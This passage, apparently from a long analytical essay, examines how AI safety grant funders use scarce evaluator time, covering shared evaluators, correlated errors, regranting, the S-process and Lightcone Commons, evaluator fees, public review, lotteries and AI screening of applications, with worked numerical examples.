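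Approval rates wouldn't settle the question either. If the agent foundations applicants were weaker, a fair fund would reject more of them, and if they were stronger, even equal approval rates would reflect a bias. People with unfamiliar ideas may also expect to be rejected and never apply.

A narrow set of grants can also reflect evaluators' beliefs rather than their limited time. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates that about $29 million of that year's $34 million went to AI. It reports an impression that earlier rounds supported a wider range of causes, and attributes the change to advances in AI.

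### Many funders, fewer independent judgements

An unusual agenda can get funded even if some funders dislike it. When several funders judge it separately, one may see something the others missed. This is less likely when the same people evaluate for several funders, as many do in AI safety.

| Person | Evaluated for |
|---|---|
| Caleb Parikh | LTFF, ARM Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Oliver Habryka | LTFF, Lightcone Commons |
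| Zvi Mowshowitz | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Nate Soares | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch | Manifund, grantmaking.ai |
| Adam Gleave | LTFF, then Manifund |

*Lightcone Commons* named seven confirmed evaluators for its first round, including the four in the table. A fifth, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, where Soares is president. Manifund (2026) named only Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch as reviewers for grantmaking.ai's $1 million round. When the ARM Fund launched, its *Grants* page listed AI safety grants that its team had already recommended at the LTFF. Parikh also planned to advise the Transformative AI Fund. An applicant to all of these funders would therefore have met some of the same people several times.

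Different evaluators can also make the same mistakes. Lightcone Commons imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, which saved applicants work but meant that a badly written application was reused with the next funder. Its staff gave each application one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and one reader asked whether those ratings would influence funding. By default, evaluators could also see one another's rankings. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, said that colleagues had very heavily influenced his view of a research group to which he gave $150,000.

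The funders' sources of money also overlap. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and offered $10 million of the roughly $20 million that Lightcone Commons hoped to distribute in its first round. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

A standard formula shows how much shared error matters. Suppose n evaluators score an application, their errors are equally large, and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of r. If each error has variance σ², the error in their average score has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. The average of m evaluators with unrelated errors would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent evaluators:

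m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r measures the extent to which evaluators make the same mistakes. It differs from the reliability in the earlier Spearman-Brown formula, which also rises when evaluators agree for good reasons.

| Evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Ten evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent evaluators. Adding ninety more like them would raise that only to 2.0. Adding one person whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 2.8, provided funders gave that person's view enough weight. On these numbers, a fund that wants to judge agendas more accurately should look for evaluators who make different mistakes before it looks for more evaluators.

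The formula describes an average, but small grants often need only one enthusiastic funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator was excited about. Shared error also makes it less likely that an applicant will find such an evaluator. Suppose an applicant with an unfamiliar agenda has a 10% chance of approval from each of ten evaluators. If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one approves is 65%. If their errors follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, the chance falls to about 40%.

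Nobody has measured r for these funders. The two Survival and Flourishing Fund panels differed a great deal, which suggests r isn't close to 1, but their published amounts reflect both their opinions of the projects and how they divided the projects between them. Zhang's impression was that LTFF managers usually agreed, partly because the fund selected people who reasoned alike, so r may be higher within a fund than between funds.

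### When an agenda needs several researchers

A fund could judge every application correctly and still end up with a poor set of grants. Researchers on the same agenda check one another's proofs, share tools and train newcomers, so an agenda may produce very little until it has a few researchers.

Suppose a fund can pay twelve researchers and is choosing among six agendas, each of which needs four people to make progress. If it puts two researchers on each agenda, none makes progress, but if it puts four on each of three agendas, those three do. Both options cost the same, and the researchers may be equally good in each.

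A manager who reads one application at a time can't see the difference, because each of the twelve applicants looks capable, has a sensible plan, and clears the funding bar. But the value of one grant depends on the others. If an agenda needs four researchers to produce a result, and the manager counts only what each grant adds at the time, the first three grants are worth nothing and the fourth is worth the whole result, so nobody would ever fund the first. If the manager instead credits each grant with a quarter of the eventual result, the first looks worthwhile, but the other three researchers may never arrive.

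After the LTFF moved to rolling applications, it was badly placed to notice when one researcher's work made a grant to another more valuable, because different managers might review their applications months apart. It would also have needed to know whom other funders were paying, because three researchers with jobs elsewhere could make a $35,000 stipend for a fourth unusually valuable.

AI safety research agendas are often small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that each of eight theoretical agendas has at most ten full-time people, and that Kosoy's has three. These estimates are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and some researchers appear under more than one.

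Concentrating researchers is risky when nobody knows which agenda is best. Suppose that only one of the six can succeed, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. Suppose also that, on the right agenda, a team of four has a 40% chance of success and a team of twelve is certain to succeed. The best way to divide the researchers then depends on how likely a team of two is to succeed on the right agenda.

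| Allocation | Chance of including the right agenda | Chance of success if a pair achieves nothing | Chance of success if a pair on the right agenda succeeds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers on each of six | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Four researchers on each of three | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Twelve researchers on one | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Splitting twelve people among three agendas is better than putting them all on one, even though the team of twelve would be certain to succeed if its agenda were the right one. Splitting them into six pairs, each on a different agenda, is better still if a pair has more than half the chance of success of a team of four. A pair has more than half that chance if the first two people make most of the progress, but much less than half if the work needs a critical mass of people.

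A fund that can tell good agendas from bad ones has more reason to concentrate its grants. Using the 25% figure for pairs, backing three agendas is the better choice only if the fund has more than a 62.5% chance of including the right one, compared with 50% for a random pick. But if the fund's managers share a blind spot, they may be confident about their three agendas and still have no better than a 50% chance.

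A fund also can't move researchers around as the example does. An agent foundations theorist who agreed to work on interpretability just to get a grant might do it badly. But a fund can look for the missing fourth person. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* page says that trainees with Coefficient's technical team may talk to potential grantees and pitch them on important neglected work. Small funds that mostly judge incoming applications depend on the right person applying.

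An agenda with too few researchers to sustain itself isn't always a waste, because its ideas may be useful elsewhere. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, finds that they rarely die out and are more often absorbed by other directions. Its timeline for agent foundations drops to a single event in 2024, when MIRI changed course, but papers on the subject kept appearing. The timeline partly reflects which events its author collected, so it can't show how many researchers the work needed to continue.

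## Ways to make more of scarce evaluators

A fund that is short of good evaluators can hire some full-time, give individuals their own budgets, share evaluators with other funders, invite public comment, use lotteries, or have AI do some of the reading. AI safety funders tried most of these methods in 2025 and 2026. Few of the resulting grants are old enough to have achieved much, so there is better evidence on how each method works and what it costs than on whether it picks better projects.

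### Full-time staff and training

The Transformative AI Fund addresses the shortage of evaluator hours most directly, by using full-time staff. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and EA Funds planned to hire a full-time programme officer who would spend more than 80% of the job on grantmaking. EA Funds also planned to hire someone to run operations for all its funds.

If Lundin and the officer each spend 80% of an 1,800-hour year on grants, they will have 2,880 hours, slightly more than Habryka's estimate for the whole LTFF in 2023. At the LTFF's ten hours per grant, they could make about 290 grants a year, which would total $10 million at the LTFF's average grant size. The new fund started with about $1 million, enough for 29 grants. At $60 an hour, two full-time staff cost $216,000 a year, which is about 2% of $10 million but more than a fifth of $1 million. Full-time staff will therefore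 be a small expense relative to grants only if the fund can raise far more money, which it is trying to do.

EA Funds declined to promise response times when it launched the fund, and warned applicants that the first few months would be slow. It said its first quarterly report, with figures on the fund's performance, would appear before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those reports rather than by the launch announcement. Response times will be the easiest result to check, because the LTFF published its own.

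Hiring is harder when few people already know the job. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, wrote that she was working on a grantmaking course for BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, and was recruiting grantmakers to help develop it. Such a course takes some of experienced grantmakers' time now in the hope of saving more later. In the earlier example, a chair with ten hours a week could check ten recommendations from newcomers, at an hour each. If a course cut each check to half an hour, the chair could decide on twenty a week.

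SoGive's grants programme tried a way of training staff that took less of senior people's time. Mid-level staff interviewed applicants, junior staff took notes and prepared material, and the most senior people mainly gave advice at key moments. A team member said in the comments on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the programme gave feedback to every applicant and that the junior staff learned a lot. But the extra steps slowed the process, which also needed people who were good at managing beginners.

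### Giving individuals their own budgets

Regranting suits experts who have some spare time but don't want to spend it working through a queue of applications. Bergal thought this was partly why Manifund recruited people more easily than the LTFF did.

However, a commenter on Bergal's post in 2023 relayed a remark from someone at Manifund that finding volunteers was easier than getting them to give money away. The commenter suggested that a regrantor with $100,000 to give should put down a $2,000 deposit and get it back after spending half the budget. Joel Becker, a regrantor who had not yet started giving, preferred a shorter deadline or a shared pot that faster regrantors could use first.

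By mid-2026, regrantors had spent $2.0 million of the $2.1 million budget for the 2025 cycle, according to Manifund. Fourteen people made the 146 grants in that cycle, but Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen together made nearly half of them, while two others gave away only $100 each.

About three-quarters of the grants were for roughly $10,000 or less, and more than a third were for less than $5,000. One was a $600 top-up for presenting a poster at a conference in Tokyo. At the LTFF's rate, three hours of review would have cost $180, or 30% of that grant. A regrantor who already knows the applicant can decide in minutes, so regranting suits very small grants particularly well. It helps much less when no regrantor knows the applicant.

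Independent budgets also make it easier for one mistaken person to fund something harmful. If 14 regrantors each consider a harmful project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one funds it is 51%. If a committee of three decided by majority vote, and each member had the same independent error rate, the chance would be 0.7%. But the committee would also turn down many unusual good projects. If each person has a 30% chance of recognising such a project, a majority of three would approve it 22% of the time, while at least one of the 14 regrantors would almost certainly fund it. Requiring a second reader only for grants with obvious risks would reduce the danger without adding a review step for the $600 travel grants.

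### Sharing evaluators between funders

The S-process lets several funders use the same evaluators without giving up control of their money. Six evaluators took part in one of its 2023 rounds (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Each evaluator specifies how valuable it would be to give each applicant another dollar at every level of funding. Software then cycles through the evaluators, assigning money on each one's behalf to the applicant for whom that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good.

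For example, suppose an evaluator thinks that the first $50,000 given to project A would be worth $10 per dollar and anything beyond that $4, while money for project B would be worth $6 per dollar. With $80,000 to assign, the evaluator recommends $50,000 for A and $30,000 for B. If another evaluator has already given A its first $50,000, the whole $80,000 goes to B, and the two don't have to negotiate over who pays for A.

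In Habryka's version for *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them and say how far they would fund each before moving to the next. Funders can list projects, evaluators, or both. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round, up to the point where one of them would stop.

Suppose one funder has $10 million to give away and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would fund the same project up to $150,000.

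| Part of the project's budget | $10M funder pays | $5M funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | About $67,000 | About $83,000 |

The smaller funder pays more because it wants the project to be larger. It could save about $33,000 by hiding its interest, letting the other funder pay the first $100,000, and adding $50,000 after the round. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, accepted in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people could game the system somewhat, but thought it would be obvious if they did. Funders can also change their allocations in response to one another until everyone approves the result. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

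This arrangement saves funders a lot of time. Habryka suggested that funders allow about 50 hours if they choose projects directly, about 10 if they choose which of the platform's evaluators to trust, and 2 to 3 if they bring their own evaluator. The eight funders on his tentative list would need 400 hours between them to choose projects themselves, but only 80 if they all relied on the platform's evaluators. The seven evaluators confirmed at launch would need at least 420 to 560 hours between them in the first round, so the total work might not fall at first. But people who know the field would do most of it, and additional funders could use their evaluations with little extra work.

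Mowshowitz's account of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows how overloaded the older version had become. The fund expected each evaluator to spend 30 hours, but over 200 applications remained after a preliminary filter, which left evaluators about nine minutes per application if they did nothing else. Mowshowitz worked well beyond 30 hours, as he had the previous year, and still felt short of time. Part of the problem was that evaluators had to return to every application several times, which he found fairly unproductive.

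In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, according to Habryka, at least one evaluator had to investigate each application. The new platform, Lightcone Commons, dropped this requirement. Its evaluators can limit themselves to subjects they know, and Mowshowitz planned to leave out most applications outside his main interests. This is a better use of an expert's time, but it disadvantages applicants whose work falls between the evaluators' specialities. Staff read every application, but an unusual one may get no further attention.

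A funder who cares about a neglected subject can pay for someone to evaluate applications on it. The Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, has its own application route on the platform. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, people who use this route are also entered in the standard round, so they get a second chance at funding without writing another application.

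### Quick grants between rounds

One reader objected that a quarterly round with a two-month review could leave applicants waiting up to five months. Habryka replied that the average wait should be closer to two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. For urgent projects, the platform also has direct grantors, who work much like regrantors but can get their money back.

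Suppose a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 today. If the project is awarded $40,000 in the next round, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $30,000. If the project is awarded nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. A grantor who starts with $100,000 and gets back 60% of the money each time could eventually make $250,000 of grants.

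The weakness is that a grantor gets the money back only when other people agree. A grantor who wants to keep a large budget therefore has a reason to choose projects that the round's evaluators already like, which are the ones that least need an early supporter. Funders can offset this by adding to the budgets of grantors whose projects later turn out well, or by repaying part of a grant that nearly succeeded in the round. *Lightcone Commons* described both options, but direct grants were to be limited in the first round.

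Lightcone Commons aimed to announce its first recommendations by about 23 October 2026, and by mid-November it had posted a report on what the round funded. Applicants who won money can now judge how quickly the round moved, but their projects have had only weeks to produce results.

### What evaluators earn

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%. A $30,000 grant therefore earns an evaluator $600, and a $1 million grant earns $20,000. Evaluating the larger grant pays better per hour unless it takes more than 33 times as long.

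Applying the 2% fee to the rates at which other funders have given money away gives an idea of what it would pay.

| Pace of grantmaking | Dollars granted per hour | Pay per hour at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2022–23, on Habryka's estimate of hours | $3,400 | $68 |
| LTFF, 2022–23, at five hours a week per manager | $7,000 | $140 |
| New Coefficient Giving grantmaker, 2026 forecast | $16,700 | $334 |
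| Lightcone Commons, first round, if seven evaluators directed $20M in 60–80 hours each | $36,000–$48,000 | $710–$950 |

The last row is an upper estimate. Habryka said that many evaluators would spend much longer than the minimum, more evaluators may have joined, funders can choose projects without an evaluator, and large funders get a discount on the fees. A person who evaluated small grants as slowly as the LTFF did would earn little more than the LTFF's $60 an hour, and far less than someone who moved large amounts of money.

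An evaluator can't earn more just by approving more applications, because the fee depends on how much money funders have entrusted to them. An evaluator entrusted with $2 million earns $40,000 whether they recommend two grants of $1 million or 67 grants of $30,000, but the 67 grants would take much more work. Habryka wrote that many of the most effective grants are small, so the fee gives evaluators a reason to avoid some of the grants he most wants them to find.

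Evaluators who care about their results or reputation may look for small grants anyway, and funders who notice good ones can entrust more money to the evaluators who found them. A funder could also pay a higher fee for small grants. A 10% fee on a $30,000 grant would earn the evaluator $3,000, enough for ten hours at $300 an hour. The higher fee would add $80,000 to the cost of every $1 million given in such grants, which may be worth paying if small grants do more good.

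Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from the same group, used flat payments. A reply under *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?* said that five evaluators received $20,000 each and that the round probably took about eight months of staff time. The programme expected to give away $5 million to $10 million, so the evaluators' pay was 1% to 2% of expected grants, about the same as the new fee. A flat payment doesn't favour large grants, but it gives evaluators no financial reason to do more than the minimum. The reply also expressed uncertainty about whether running such rounds was sustainable. Lightcone Commons' 3% fee, which would bring in up to $600,000 on a $20 million round, is meant to cover the cost of running them.

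### Reviewing in public

Grantmaking.ai makes applications public so that other people can help evaluate them. This addresses complaints that several funders investigate the same applicant separately and that they recruit evaluators from too small a circle. People could also show funders their judgement by commenting thoughtfully on the platform before they have a job or a budget. *We're building grantmaking.ai* calls this a proving ground for new grantmakers.

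The donor Anton Makiievskyi funded its first round, which offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Three reviewers evaluated the applications. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, and the remaining $900,000 was enough for 18 to 180 grants. They opened the round at the end of June 2026 and aimed to make every decision by 28 July, a much shorter wait than most funders offer. Manifund handled the payments, and its terms required grantees to post public updates every quarter. Those updates should make this round easier to evaluate in hindsight than the LTFF's early grants were.

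A reader of *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* worried that people would be swayed by the first few comments or by well-known names, and suggested collecting everyone's views privately before showing them the discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round.

The worry is serious. Suppose each commenter, judging alone, would be right about an application 70% of the time. If 15 people judged independently and the majority decided, they would be wrong only 5% of the time. If they instead commented in turn, and everyone joined the leading side once it was two comments ahead, the group would settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. Adding more commenters would hardly help, because the later ones would only repeat the earlier ones. The reader's suggestion would avoid most of this with almost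 no extra effort.

Public applications also deter people who want privacy, as some LTFF grantees did. Grantmaking.ai lets applicants keep certain sensitive details private, but someone who doesn't want an employer to know they are applying may go elsewhere. The organisers acknowledged that public criticism could hurt people and that applicants might try to win popularity contests. They thought they could manage both problems, perhaps by showing negative comments only to verified funders.

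More comments help only if there are good applications to comment on. Someone answering questions about the round thought there was plenty of money but few great applicants. If that is right, the platform might do more good by attracting projects than by helping people choose among them.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which of several good applications is best, a fund can choose among them by lottery. In 2022, the British Academy began to do this with research grants of up to £10,000. Its reviewers decided which applications were good enough, and a random draw then picked the winners. A draw also appeals to a fund that worries about narrow recruitment, because every applicant above the threshold has the same chance, whether or not they know a fund manager.

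The loss depends on how many applications enter the draw. The table uses the earlier model, in which a fund approves 30% of applications and one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2.

| How the fund chooses its 30% | Average quality of funded applicants |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, top scores win | 0.76 |
| One reviewer, top scores win | 0.52 |
| One reviewer, top 20% win and half of the next 20% win by lot | 0.50 |
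| One reviewer, top half enter a draw | 0.36 |

Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. Choosing at random among everyone in the top half wastes much of what the reviewer has learned, but limiting the draw to borderline applications loses almost nothing, since one unreliable reviewer's score just above the bar is very weak evidence that an application deserves to be above it.

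Drawing lots saves time only if the fund would otherwise have studied the borderline applications further. The LTFF had 878 applications in the year or so to March 2023. The borderline fifth would have been about 176, and spending five hours on each would have taken 880 hours. But the earlier value-of-information calculation suggested that extra review is worth the most for these applications. A fund that has the capacity for interviews and reference checks should probably do them first, then draw lots among the applications it still can't decide between.

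The draw would also produce unusually good evidence about the effect of marginal grants, because chance alone would decide which 88 of the 176 applicants won money. If the fund followed up on both groups three years later, any large difference between them would be due to the grants. The fund could reliably detect a gap of about 21 percentage points in the share who had gone on to do good safety work. Donors would learn more about marginal grants from this than the LTFF learned in nine years.

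### Giving some of the work to AI

AI safety funders already use language models in evaluation. Mowshowitz found the tools in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round very helpful, and thought there were still easy improvements to make. One tool suggested how evaluators could improve their notes, using a checklist of seven features that had made past notes useful. A commenter who helped run the process said this was one of roughly five to ten ways they used AI that year. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators get a generous budget for language models and can build their own methods instead of following a set rubric.

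These uses leave the decision to a person. The organisers of grantmaking.ai also want AI to help triage applications, gather background on applicants, and notice when an organisation is running out of money. Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 456* (2026) that he was trying to model some parts of AI grantmaking and might one day automate them. He asked people who knew the field how much they valued about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. In a second survey, they predicted his answers, which would help him separate differences in worldview from noise in the numbers people chose. If he succeeds, a model could apply a funder's values consistently to hundreds of applications, though the funder would still need to know whether each applicant was likely to achieve anything.

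The first reading of applications is the obvious job to automate. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) is a funder's account of reviewing more than 100 emailed applications for work on AI systems that accept correction from people. The funder found about 75% of them unpromising and thought only one kind deserved much time, those that might be either very promising or an attempt to trick the funder. An AI model that reliably removed the unpromising applications would leave more time for the ones that are hard to judge.

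Even a small error rate can cost a fund more than it saves by screening applications with a model. Suppose a fund gets 1,000 applications, of which 100 deserve money, and a model rejects 500, including 10 of the good ones. At 20 minutes per application, the fund saves 167 hours, worth about $10,000 at $60 an hour. If each lost project would have received $34,600 and been 1.5 times as good as the funding bar, the fund loses about $173,000 of value. On these numbers, the model would be worth using only if it wrongly rejected fewer than 1 in 100 good applications.

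That comparison assumes that managers would make no mistakes. If they would have rejected the same number of good applications at a glance, the model saves the 167 hours at no loss. A fund can check the model by having managers fully review a random sample of its rejections. If 10 of the model's 500 rejections were good applications, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. Until it has run this test, a fund could use the model only to decide which applications managers read first, so that a person still looks at every application before rejecting it.

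Using the same model at several funders also carries a risk. If three funders each have a 20% chance of mistakenly rejecting an applicant, and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject the applicant less than 1% of the time. If all three rely on one model and so make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%.

AI also adds to evaluators' work. A graduate who once needed a weekend to write a clear proposal can now have AI write one in minutes and send versions of it to every funder. Lightcone Commons gives each application a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Evaluators can use the score to judge when fluent prose is poor evidence of clear thinking, but a good researcher with weak English may have used AI for sensible reasons. Alexander encountered a more troubling problem in 2025. In his results post, he told the 612 rejected applicants to his programme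 that a few of them were suffering from "LLM psychosis", delusions encouraged by conversations with chatbots, and urged those few to get help (Astral Codex Ten).

As written proposals become less informative, evaluators will have to rely more on finished work, references and conversations with applicants. Interviewing an applicant takes longer than reading a form, and a reference is most useful when the evaluator knows the person who gave it. Unless funds set aside time to interview people they don't know, applications that are easy to write could make them depend even more on their existing networks.
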